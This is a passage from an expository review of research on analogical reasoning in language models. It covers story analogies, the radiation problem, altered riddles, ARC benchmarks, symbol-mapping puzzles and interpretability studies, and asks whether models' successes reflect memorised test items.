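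The same study used another group of stories from the inventory, published by Wharton and colleagues in 1994. The models had to find the one analogous story among three. GPT-4o did best, with 13 of 28 right. Guessing would match or beat that score about one time in ten. The correct story was always second or third in these prompts, so a preference for the first option would have lowered the scores. Both groups of stories are in the same public archive, so if exposure to it had given the models the answers, they should have done well on both.

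### More stories

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives* (2025), de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli repeated the UCLA experiments on matrices, letter strings and stories with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They enlarged the story set to give the experiment enough statistical power, which supports the view that 18 stories are too few. The effects the UCLA team reported for stories and matrices were again statistically significant and in the same direction, but Mixtral didn't beat people on letter strings.

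This makes it less likely that the story result was an accident of one model or a small sample. It is weaker evidence about memorisation, because a combined result for original and added stories could hide a difference between them. If Mixtral did equally well on the original stories and on newly written ones, item memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

In 2024, Sourati and colleagues created a much larger collection, Analogical Reasoning over Narratives (ARN). *When Models Know More Than They Say* describes how they built its 1,096 problems from short stories that online workers had written to illustrate proverbs, such as "slow and steady wins the race". Each problem has a main story, an analogous story that illustrates the same proverb, and a distractor that illustrates a different one. The distractor can share more characters, goals or settings with the main story than the analogous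 story does, so ARN tests surface similarity more directly than Gentner's far pairs. According to Lewis and Mitchell, people did substantially better on ARN than any of the models Sourati and colleagues tested, especially on far analogies.

Matching stories by proverb is a looser standard than matching them by causal structure. In one story of a matching pair, a business owner remembers early struggles and says that the best gold goes through the hottest furnace. In the other, a young presenter grows stronger through repeated setbacks. The stories have the same moral, but few of their events correspond. A solver could label each story with a proverb and compare the labels. Language models are trained on many texts about proverbs, so memory could help them even if the stories themselves were not in the training data.

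### What a model encodes and what it answers

A model might internally represent how two stories are alike and still give the wrong answer. *When Models Know More Than They Say*, from April 2026, tested this with ARN and small Llama 3 models. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to rank stories by whether they shared a proverb with a given story. They also asked the Llama models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to score 20 candidate stories in random order.

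They measured success by average precision. One goes down the ranking, notes at each right story what share of the stories so far are right, and averages those shares. If the only two right stories are in first and fourth place, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Average precision | Right story scored above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | |
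| Llama, 1 billion parameters, asked directly | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, asked directly | 0.35 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 89% |

The probe did no better than the Llama models' own answers, so there is no sign that the models encoded knowledge of the analogies that their answers didn't show. They may have encoded very little. When asked directly, they scored a right story above a wrong one no more often than chance, so an average precision of 0.35 is probably close to guessing. Comparing the stories' vectors without training a probe gave almost the same precision, 0.32.

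The paper's title comes from another task, finding lines with parallel phrasing in Augustine's Latin sermons. The probe scored 0.93 on this task, while the same small Llama model scored 0.18 when prompted. However, parallel lines tend to be close together, and a method that used only the distance between lines scored 0.98. The probe's success may therefore reflect position in the text more than knowledge of rhetoric.

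GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the stories than the Llama models. The candidates were in random order, so position can't explain this. Surface similarity is also an unlikely explanation, because the wrong candidates included stories that resembled the main one. Memorisation is harder to rule out because ARN was public well before either model came out, and both could have trained on the stories along with their proverbs. The researchers couldn't probe these two models because their parameters are private, so the study gives no evidence about how they represent the stories.

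## The radiation problem and the general's story

Karl Duncker's radiation problem requires the solver to use one story to work out what to do in a different situation, which is more demanding than choosing between two finished stories, as in the story tests. Psychologists have written about the problem for decades, so a model is more likely to have seen its solution than the answer to almost any other analogy problem.

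### The 1980 experiments

The doctor in the problem must destroy a stomach tumour with rays while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The intended answer, aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, is called the convergence solution. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects reached it, and both needed prompting. More suggested sending the rays down the oesophagus (29%) or operating to clear a path (40%), although the problem rules out an operation.

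Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students the story of the general, who must split up his army because a large force would set off mines on the roads to the fortress. Of the students told to use the story, 76% gave at least part of the convergence solution, compared with 8% of those who read no story.

The students' solutions followed the details of the story they read. In another version, the general finds a road without mines and sends the whole army along it. Seven of the ten students who read that version suggested using an open passage to the tumour, such as the oesophagus, and only one suggested convergence.

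In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two unrelated ones, supposedly for a test of recall. Only 3 of the 15 students given no hint then solved the tumour problem, compared with 11 of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help. Both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so most of the students without a hint remembered a useful story but didn't use it.

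### How far the solution has spread

Unlike the hawk story, which is hard to find outside research on analogy, the radiation problem is easy to find, usually with its solution. The University of Michigan's online repository has the full 1980 article. According to Holyoak and Koh's *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (1987), Gleitman's 1981 textbook *Psychology* explained the solution with an illustration. Davies (2003) listed the parts of the solution in a web summary of the 1980 article, and Webb and colleagues mention a teaching wiki that discusses the analogy.

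Other researchers have repeated the material in their papers. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) restate the problem and name its solution. *Creative Interference and States of Potentiality in Analogy Problem Solving* (2013) reprints the general's story and the problem in its appendices, and *How Creative Ideas Take Shape* (2015) gives the story, the problem and the solution within a few lines. These sources were all published before GPT-3's training data ends in 2021, though some may have gone online later than they appeared in print.

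Later models have had more chances to learn the solution. The preprint by Webb and colleagues includes the problem and GPT-3's correct answers, and *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) describes the problem, the story, the solution and the students' success rates.

GPT-3 named the year and journal of the 1980 study, but its output gave no sign that it had memorised the analogy itself. This is possible because many texts cite the study without describing the problem. For example, Gentner's entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites it as evidence that people often fail to think of useful earlier cases, but does not mention a tumour or a fortress.

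### GPT-3's answers

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 the problem under four conditions that resemble those of the 1980 experiments.

| What came before the problem | GPT-3's answer | Students who gave the convergence solution in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Put a radioactive source in or near the tumour | 8% |
| The general's story | Convergence | 41% |
| The general's story and two unrelated stories | A radioactive source, or a focused beam from outside | 20% |
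| The same three stories and a hint | Convergence | 92% |

Webb and colleagues call this a qualitative evaluation. Their preprint prints one answer for each condition and doesn't report how often GPT-3 gave it. A model that gives the convergence solution to the bare problem half the time could still miss it in a single attempt. The resemblance between GPT-3's four answers and the students' percentages is therefore only suggestive.

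The prompts also differed in their headings. The transcript of the second condition labels the general's story the "source story" and the tumour problem the "target problem", which are technical terms from research on analogy. If GPT-3 received those headings, they may have acted as a hint. In the third condition, the stories had numbers and titles instead. GPT-3 may have failed there because the prompt no longer identified a source, rather than because it contained extra stories.

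GPT-3's answer to the bare problem was medically reasonable, since doctors do treat some tumours by placing a radioactive source inside them, a technique called brachytherapy. In the third condition, GPT-3 also suggested stereotactic radiotherapy, which in practice usually aims beams at a tumour from many angles. But it mentioned only one focused beam, so its answer would not have met Gick and Holyoak's requirement that the rays come from different directions.

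Gick and Holyoak noted that standard radiotherapy already worked on nearly the same principle as the convergence solution, with the machine rotating around the patient so that the tumour received the largest total dose. A model could therefore have learned the solution from medical texts, even if its training data included no psychology.

### Does failing alone rule out memory?

Webb and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-3 succeeded because of earlier exposure, though they advise caution. GPT-3's failure to solve the radiation problem without a story gives their view some support. Holyoak and Koh had tested how earlier exposure affects people. They compared 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the problem with 10 students who used other textbooks. Three to seven days after the first group had discussed the problem in class, 86% of that group gave the convergence solution, compared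 with 10% of the second group. If GPT-3 had learned the solution as well as the first group had, it would probably have given it without a story.

The failure is much weaker evidence about memories that need a cue. Gick and Holyoak's students could recall the general's story and still miss its relevance. Models can also fail to use a famous solution. Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave ChatGPT-4 the problem of doubling the area of a square, which Socrates puts to an uneducated boy in Plato's dialogue. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* explains that in Plato's solution, the sides of the new square are as long as the diagonal of the old one. ChatGPT-4 used algebra instead, according to ScienceBlog's *ChatGPT stumbles through ancient Greek math like a confused student*. It had almost certainly trained on texts that give the geometric solution.

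The general's story could therefore have cued something GPT-3 had stored about converging rays. However, the wording of its answer suggests it was adapting the story. It proposed dividing the rays "into small groups" and sending each one "down a different path", which describes soldiers more naturally than rays. An answer recalled from a textbook would more likely have mentioned several weak rays from different directions.

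The story about the road without mines would make a better test, because a model that has memorised the famous pairing might give the convergence solution as soon as the prompt mentions a general and a fortress. If the model follows the story instead, it should give the oesophagus solution, as most of the students did.

### Less familiar stories

Webb and colleagues also tried two less well-known stories from Holyoak and Koh. In one, the filament of an expensive lightbulb has broken. A strong laser could fuse it but would also break the glass, so a research assistant aims several weak lasers at the filament from different directions. In the other, ultrasound is used to separate wires that have fused together. GPT-3 gave the convergence solution after each story.

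GPT-3 therefore didn't need the general's story to solve the tumour problem. But the problem and its solution were still famous, and a story about a lightbulb surrounded by lasers could cue a memorised answer just as one about a fortress could. To rule this out, researchers would have to replace the tumour problem as well as the story.

Here too, GPT-3 seems to have adapted the story. The laser story ends by explaining that each spot on the glass received a weak beam from only one laser, and GPT-3 said almost the same about the healthy tissue and the rays. The story and the problem also describe their difficulties in nearly identical sentences. A solver could get the answer by replacing the laser with a ray, the glass with tissue and the filament with a tumour. This mapping is correct, but the matching sentences make it easy to find.

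Holyoak and Koh wrote two harder versions in which each machine is too weak to repair the bulb alone and the glass is not the obstacle. The assistant still uses several machines from different directions, but for a different reason.

| Story | Solved the tumour problem before a hint | Solved it before or after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
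| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Replacing the laser with ultrasound made students less likely to use the story unprompted, but had little effect overall once they had a hint. Changing the obstacle reduced their success both before and after the hint. Both stories that Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 had fragile glass, so their trials don't show whether changing the obstacle would have affected GPT-3. If it had done equally well after all four stories, any mention of converging beams might have been enough to produce the answer.

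### The gumball task

Holyoak, Junn and Billman's 1984 task for children is less famous than the radiation problem, and GPT-3's answers showed no sign of familiarity with the study. The solver has to move gumballs from a nearby bowl to an empty one out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard and a cardboard tube. Children first hear about a genie who wants to move his jewels to a new bottle. In one story, he uses a magic staff to pull the new bottle closer. Children who hear this story often use the cane to pull the empty bowl towards them.

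Given the same story, GPT-3 proposed cutting the tube in half, making a rope from strips of posterboard, and pulling the cane so that the gumballs would somehow travel to the other bowl. When the researchers asked about the analogy, GPT-3 correctly matched the two bottles with the two bowls and the jewels with the gumballs. Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 could map the analogy but lacked the physical reasoning to use it.

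Their transcript partly supports this explanation. GPT-3 matched the staff with "the rope and walking cane", and they acknowledge in the supplement that it missed the specific match between the staff and the cane. Only that match leads to the solution. GPT-3's difficulty may therefore have been partly with the mapping, although its plan also made little physical sense.

GPT-3 did better after a second story, in which the genie rolls his magic carpet into a tube and sends the jewels through it. It rolled up a piece of posterboard and ran it between the bowls, which is close to what children do after this story, but it added unnecessary steps, such as pushing the gumballs through with the cane. A ready-made cardboard tube was available, and GPT-3 hadn't suggested rolling up the posterboard without the story. Although this is only one answer, it looks more like the influence of the story than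 a memorised solution.

### Newer models and a new problem

Published trials of the leading models of 2026 on the bare radiation problem are hard to find. Given how many texts contain the solution, these models probably know it. If a model immediately names Duncker and describes the converging rays, the task can no longer measure whether it can transfer a solution from one situation to another. The measure depends on a comparison:

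effect of the story = success rate with the story − success rate without it

In 1980, 76% of students solved the problem with the story and 8% without it, a difference of 68 percentage points. If a model always solves the problem without the story, the story can't raise its score, however well the model reasons. Gick and Holyoak discarded the results of students who already knew the problem, but researchers can't easily replace a model with one that hasn't seen it.

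Researchers can, however, write a new problem. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) gave GPT-4 a story containing the radiation problem and its solution. They then asked how a factory could get enough supplies when neither the roads nor the railways could carry them all. The analogous solution is to split the supplies between several routes. GPT-4 used the analogy in only 1 of 15 attempts without a hint, but in all 15 after a hint that one of the stories might help. Business students rarely used it in either condition (6% and 9%).

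A memorised answer about tumours wouldn't solve the factory problem, so GPT-4 must have adapted the idea. But the hint also made it use the radiation story where it didn't belong. Another story in the experiment was about sailors who believed that dolphins rescued people, because only the survivors could tell their tales. It was meant to help explain why a training scheme had succeeded with volunteers and failed with everyone else. After the hint, GPT-4 claimed to use the radiation story in 14 of 15 answers to the training problem. The students made that mistake in 6 of 46 answers.

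GPT-4 therefore seems to have used whatever stories it had, whether or not they fitted. Its 15 attempts are weaker evidence than answers from 15 people would be, because its answers varied little. The tests date from September 2024, so newer models may be more selective.

### Familiar puzzles with changed facts

Another way to detect a memorised solution is to change a famous puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues did this with 30 riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). In one, a cowboy rides in on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday. This is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick to find.

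| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended reasoning. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from treating the riddle as a trick question. The altered riddles still include the question "How is this possible?", which invites a clever answer, but people given the same question mostly answered literally.

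Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Greater general ability should have helped with both versions, so the result is good evidence that memory of the originals was causing errors. Memory didn't affect all models equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% across both kinds of riddle and usually took the altered ones literally.

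Extended reasoning doesn't always prevent the mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly concluded that their number would stay the same. A reasoning model rejected that interpretation as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

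Individual examples like this don't show how common the mistake is. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes well-known puzzles that people edited to make them trivial. Gemini gave the same answer, 10, to the original and edited versions of a puzzle about 100 lockers. But the editors were instructed to check that large models still got the edited puzzles wrong, so a high failure rate on these puzzles would partly reflect how the editors chose them.

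Researchers could alter the tumour problem in the same way, by stating that several weak rays meeting at one point have no more effect than a single weak ray. Convergence would then fail, and the doctor would need another method, such as sending a strong ray down the oesophagus. A model that still recommended convergence would probably be repeating the usual answer. The researchers could also ask whether two weak rays do more damage than one, to check whether the model had understood the new fact.

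## Analogy tasks written to be absent from the training data

An altered riddle or tumour problem still resembles the original, so a model may give the original's answer. Researchers can avoid this by writing problems whose answers don't appear in the model's training data. The model can't have memorised these answers, although its training data may include many examples of the same format or concepts.

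### Ways to make a problem new

A program can generate problems from rules, as Webb and colleagues did with the digit matrices. Whether a model could have stored the answers depends on how many problems the rules allow. The puzzle a b c d to a b c e moves the last letter one place forward in the alphabet. Only 22 runs of four consecutive letters allow this, so the web could easily contain every simple puzzle of this kind. Filling six places with different words from a list of 10,000 gives about 10²⁴ puzzles, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that solves a random sample of these must be doing something other than recalling answers, but it may have learned the rules from similar puzzles.

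Using arbitrary symbols or words keeps a model from relying on word association. In a pattern such as "lamp river lamp", the meaning of "lamp" doesn't suggest what comes next. The pattern itself is still familiar, since it also occurs in rhyme schemes and computer code. Researchers can control which patterns a model has seen by training a small one on artificial data, as in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), but the results may not apply to a model trained on the web.

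Keeping test items private protects their answers unless someone leaks them. The best-known example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some puzzles unpublished for official scoring.

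Keeping test puzzles private doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a company could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles could cover most of what the private ones require. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 was given grids of digits with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are ARC's colour codes. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though not that it had seen the private puzzles.

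Scores on public and private puzzles are also hard to compare. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), eight systems scored 5 to 38 percentage points lower on private puzzles from the first ARC test than on public ones, but the private puzzles were harder. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.1% on public puzzles and 72.9% on private ones. Its designers had tuned it on the public set, so even this small gap could come from tuning rather than memorised answers. And training on similar puzzles would raise both scores without creating a gap.

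The simplest way to guarantee that test problems are absent from a model's training data is to write them after that data ends. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the next model, and it fails if the company keeps fine-tuning the current one or if the model can search the web during the test. New problems can also use a format the model already knows from its training data.

### Mapping words to symbols

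Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, combined familiar concepts with arbitrary symbols. In one of their puzzles, the solver has to supply the symbols for the last word:

| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| horse | `* * * *` |
| cat | `* * * *` |
| ant | `! ! ! ! ! !` |
| bee | `! ! ! ! ! !` |
| chicken | `! !` |
| spider | `! ! ! ! ! ! ! !` |
| dog | `* * * *` |
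| human | ? |

The number of symbols equals the number of legs. Mammals get asterisks and other animals get exclamation marks, so the answer for this two-legged mammal is `* *`, which appears in no other row. A solver that copied the other mammals would write four asterisks, and one that copied the other two-legged animal would write two exclamation marks. The chicken also shows that wings don't count as legs.

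A model has surely learned from text that spiders have eight legs, and it needs this fact to solve the problem. The new part is working out which facts about the animals determine the symbols. Musker and colleagues argue that existing theories don't explain how people do this. Gentner's theory starts from statements that already pick out the relevant relations. Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Mitchell, can redescribe a problem as it works, but researchers have applied it successfully only to artificial material such as letter strings.

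The team tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University. A study of semantic structure, in which the symbols depend on how the words relate to one another, included 132 of them. The other 62 took part in a study of semantic content, in which the symbols depend on properties of each word, as in the animal puzzle. Each person answered four questions of one type and saw the intended answer after each. The models' prompts likewise included the earlier questions and correct answers.

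The seven models were Pythia-12B, Falcon-40B, GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B. The researchers scored each answer on whether it matched the intended one, but accepted that other answers could be reasonable.

### Changing the order and the words

In the structure study's basic puzzle, "square" is `C C C`, "rectangle" is `c c c` and "circle" is `C C`, so "oval" should be `c c`. Pythia gave the intended answer 0% of the time, Falcon about 10%, GPT-3 50% and Claude 2 60%. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama did not do significantly worse than people. Musker and colleagues then changed the puzzles to find out what the solvers relied on.

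| Change | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in a different order | Little or no drop | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| Irrelevant row added, such as "pillow" with `A P` | 25 points lower | 25 points lower | 25 points lower | 25 points lower |
| Words removed, leaving only the symbols | 90% right | 90% right | 80% right | 50% right |
| Unrelated words throughout | 15 points below the basic puzzle | 60 points below | 50 points below | About as low as the other models |
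| Unrelated last word only | 50 points below the version without words | 80 points below | 50 points below | 40 points below |
| Several pairs of words, so that the symbols alone aren't enough | 70% right | 35% right | 70% right | 35% right |

On the reordered puzzles, Claude 3's odds of giving the intended answer were about a sixth of people's, and Llama's were about a tenth. In the basic order, each word comes just before its partner, but after reordering, the solver has to work out which word goes with "oval". So the models' earlier success must have depended partly on position, as GPT-4's did on the digit matrices.

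People and GPT-4 could usually continue the symbols without the words, so success on the basic puzzle doesn't show that a solver mapped the words to the symbols. The version with several pairs is a better test. In one example, "pants" is `H # H`, "glove" is `X # X`, "torso" is `V`, "foot" is `Z`, "head" is `M` and "shirt" is `V # V`. A shirt covers the torso and a hat covers the head, so "hat" should be `M # M`. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have to guess among four reasonable answers and would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama did only a little better than that, while Claude 3 did as well as people.

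The unrelated words affected models much more than people. People mostly ignored words such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug" and continued the symbols. GPT-4 could also continue the symbols when it saw no words, but it often failed when the unrelated words were included. The human result is imprecise because only eight people took this version and six took a reordered form of it. All eight people in the first group got full marks on one of their two sets of questions.

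In their introduction, Musker and colleagues write that models struggled with irrelevant distractors. Their results support this for the unrelated words but not for the added row, which lowered the scores of people and models alike by about the same amount.

Small changes to the prompt also moved GPT-4's score on the puzzles without words between about 20% and 100%, mainly because some prompts led it to start a new question instead of finishing the last one. A low score could therefore mean that GPT-4 had done the wrong task.

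### Finding the relevant property

In the content study, the symbols alone wouldn't reveal the intended answer. They could depend on one category (mammal or not), two categories (a relative's gender and generation), a number (how many legs), or both a number and a category.

| What sets the symbols | People | GPT-4 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 70% | 70% | 40–50% |
| Two categories | 40% | 70% | 40–50% |
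| A number | 60% | 20–30% | 40–50% |
| A number and a category | 50% | 20–30% | 20% |

GPT-4 beat people on puzzles with two categories but did badly whenever it had to produce a particular number of symbols. It also failed a simpler character-count check that didn't depend on word meaning. Poor counting therefore explains these errors better than a failure to find the analogy, which supports Webb and colleagues' argument about shuffled alphabets.

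Claude 3 scored between 40% and 70% and didn't differ significantly from people on any of the four types. Musker and colleagues conclude that it matched human performance, but with 14 to 16 people per type, the study could have missed a large difference. On the one-category puzzles, Claude 3's estimated odds of success were 0.44 times people's (95% confidence interval about 0.19 to 1.04).

Claude 3 performed worse when asked to reason step by step. In one puzzle, "square" is `E K C`, "rectangle" is `E % K % C` and "circle" is `C K E`, so "oval" should be `C % K % E`. Claude 3 treated some of the letters as standing for the names of the shapes and gave answers such as `O K O`. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved this puzzle, but the researchers report no other tests of that model.

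### A possible account of human analogy

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a process that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the process that does produce it. Musker and colleagues conclude that language models may offer a how-possibly explanation of human analogical reasoning but are unlikely to offer a how-actually explanation.

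They base the first part on the scores. The models have no built-in machinery for analogy, and their training is mostly predicting text. If that is enough to solve these puzzles about as often as people do, theorists who think people need special machinery have to explain why. The models can't show how children learn to reason, though, because they train on far more words than any child hears.

The different effects of order and unrelated words support the second part, as do the errors in the structure study. Claude 3's scores were the closest to people's overall, but only 4% of its wrong answers copied a string from the question, compared with 19% of people's and 24% of GPT-4's. A model can therefore match people's scores while making quite different mistakes. But these differences may come partly from how models process text rather than how they find analogies.

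Musker and colleagues also suggest that earlier claims of human-level analogy look premature, given GPT-3's poor results. This comparison is weak because they tested text-davinci-002, while Webb and colleagues based their claim on the later text-davinci-003. The puzzles have also been public since the study, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### Reasoning models on new puzzles

On the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of ARC puzzles from 2025, the winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025. The December 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning systems can run offline, so testers don't have to send the private puzzles to an AI company. Their designers can still train them on similar puzzles, as the 2025 winners did.

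ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games instead of pairs of grids. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take on their first try.

| Model and time of the result | Private ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | 0.51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard set-up | 62.7% |

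The first two scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a different set-up with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, according to the news site EconoTimes (October 2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6, which did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compact a long history to make room for more. The low scores in July therefore partly measured what the test set-up let the model remember.

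These games test exploration and planning as well as abstraction, so they are only indirect evidence about analogy. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests analogy more directly, using 200 grid puzzles based on everyday objects and physical events. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the final amount of cold water equals the total amount of ice and hot water that went into it. A solver who recognises melting can work out the rule much more easily.

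| | Puzzles solved, exact answers only |
|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, any of 12 attempts | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, any of 12 attempts | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, any of 12 attempts | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, any of 12 attempts | 7.2% |

The 80 participants were undergraduates, and their figure is an average over all their answers. The models had far more attempts, so the table understates the gap. But Chen and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting, which may have lowered some of their scores. One author marked all the answers by hand.

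Finding the analogy seemed to help models solve the puzzles. On the few puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro named the right analogy every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never named it and solved none. But the ability to read the grids could have helped Gemini both name the analogy and solve the puzzles.

A model can produce a correct grid without fully grasping the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) used public puzzles from the first ARC test and added five tasks about each rule, such as defining it, generating examples and working backwards.

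| Model, at low reasoning effort | Correct grid | Passed all five other tasks | Expected if the five results were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |

The drop looks dramatic partly because occasional errors add up, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*. The models passed all five tasks more often than independent errors would predict, so success on one task was correlated with success on the others. Without human scores on the same tasks, the drop doesn't show that models understand the rules less well than people do.

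The best systems have largely closed the gap on ARC. Models from late 2025 had not closed it on ARCANA, though newer models would probably do better. Published repeats of the tests with reordered rows and unrelated words are hard to find, so it is unclear whether reasoning models still have trouble with them. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* notes that no systematic assessment of systems like GPT-5.2 on verbal analogy and metaphor was available.

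### How a model handles arbitrary words

If researchers can examine a model's internal activity, they can study how it reaches an answer. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Webb was one of the authors. They gave the model two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary words and asked it to complete a third:

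lamp river lamp

cloud fork cloud

stone glass ?

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "stone". In the other pattern, ABB, it would be "glass". The model got 95% of these puzzles right.

The researchers traced the process to three groups of attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each example. At the second "lamp", they register that the word matches the first one, which marks it as an A.
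2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks from the finished examples to predict that the next word should also be an A.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that has the role of A in the unfinished example, which is "stone".

To test this, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the activity of certain heads from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other pattern. Since the last word was the same, the copied activity must have carried its role. Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost all the heads in the model were off.

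This is good evidence that the model applied an abstract pattern, because it had no stored answer to recall. However, the only relation involved was whether two words were the same. The heads' activity also kept some information about the particular words, so their "symbols" were not completely abstract.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models on the same two patterns to find out when such a mechanism develops. They replaced a model's internal mark for A with its mark for B, or the reverse, and measured how often the answer flipped to fit the other pattern. A high flip rate suggests that the model uses abstract roles.

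The flip rate was higher when the training data was more varied. When models first reached 95% accuracy, the rate was 0% for those trained on 50 different words, 5% for 100 words, and close to 100% for 500 or more. With 100 words, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%. Models trained on few words also developed the mechanism if training continued for long enough.

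In another experiment, some words appeared only as A in training and others only as B. When this was true of every word, models still scored almost perfectly on new puzzles of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. They had learned which words usually had which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, models with a 100-word vocabulary failed, while models with a larger vocabulary still succeeded. A model can therefore score highly on familiar material by using a shortcut that fails when the roles are reversed, even if it has memorised none of the test items.

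Word relations such as opposites may work differently. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations in four open models. They ranked attention heads by how much each affected the answer, and separately by how similar its activity stayed when the same relation appeared in another language or as multiple choice. No head was in the top five of both rankings in any of the models.

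In one test, the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with French translations and then gave the word "salty". The researchers added activity recorded while the model processed multiple-choice questions about opposites. Activity from the heads with stable representations raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. Activity from the heads that drove answers raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the multiple-choice answers began with one. The model represented the relation in a general way, but the heads that most affected its answers were tied to the format. This could help explain why models do well on a familiar format and fail when it changes.

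A model can also represent the right relation internally and still answer incorrectly. The earlier study *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* found cases of this with the relations "opposite" and "category".

These studies make it harder to argue that language models can only retrieve stored text. They don't show how GPT-3 solved love : hate :: rich : ?, since nobody outside OpenAI can examine its internal activity. Even an open model that can apply a relation may recall a stored answer instead. To find out, researchers would have to trace its activity on published items and on matched new ones. If switching off the heads it needs for the new items didn't change its answers to the published ones, stored answers would be a likely explanation.

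### A protocol for a clean study

Four-term verbal analogies would suit a study of memorisation best, because there are enough published items to detect a small difference between scores on published and new ones. The UCLA, Sternberg and Nigro, and Jones sets together contain 400. If a model got about 90% right on those and on 400 new items, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. Only 18 source stories have been published. If a model got about 80% right on those and on 100 new stories, the margin of error would be about 20 points.

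Researchers would write 600 new items without help from a language model, because a model might reproduce published ones. Each new item would match a published item in its relation, the familiarity of its words, and how strongly each option is associated with the third term. The researchers would randomly assign 400 items to the first test and keep the other 200 in reserve.

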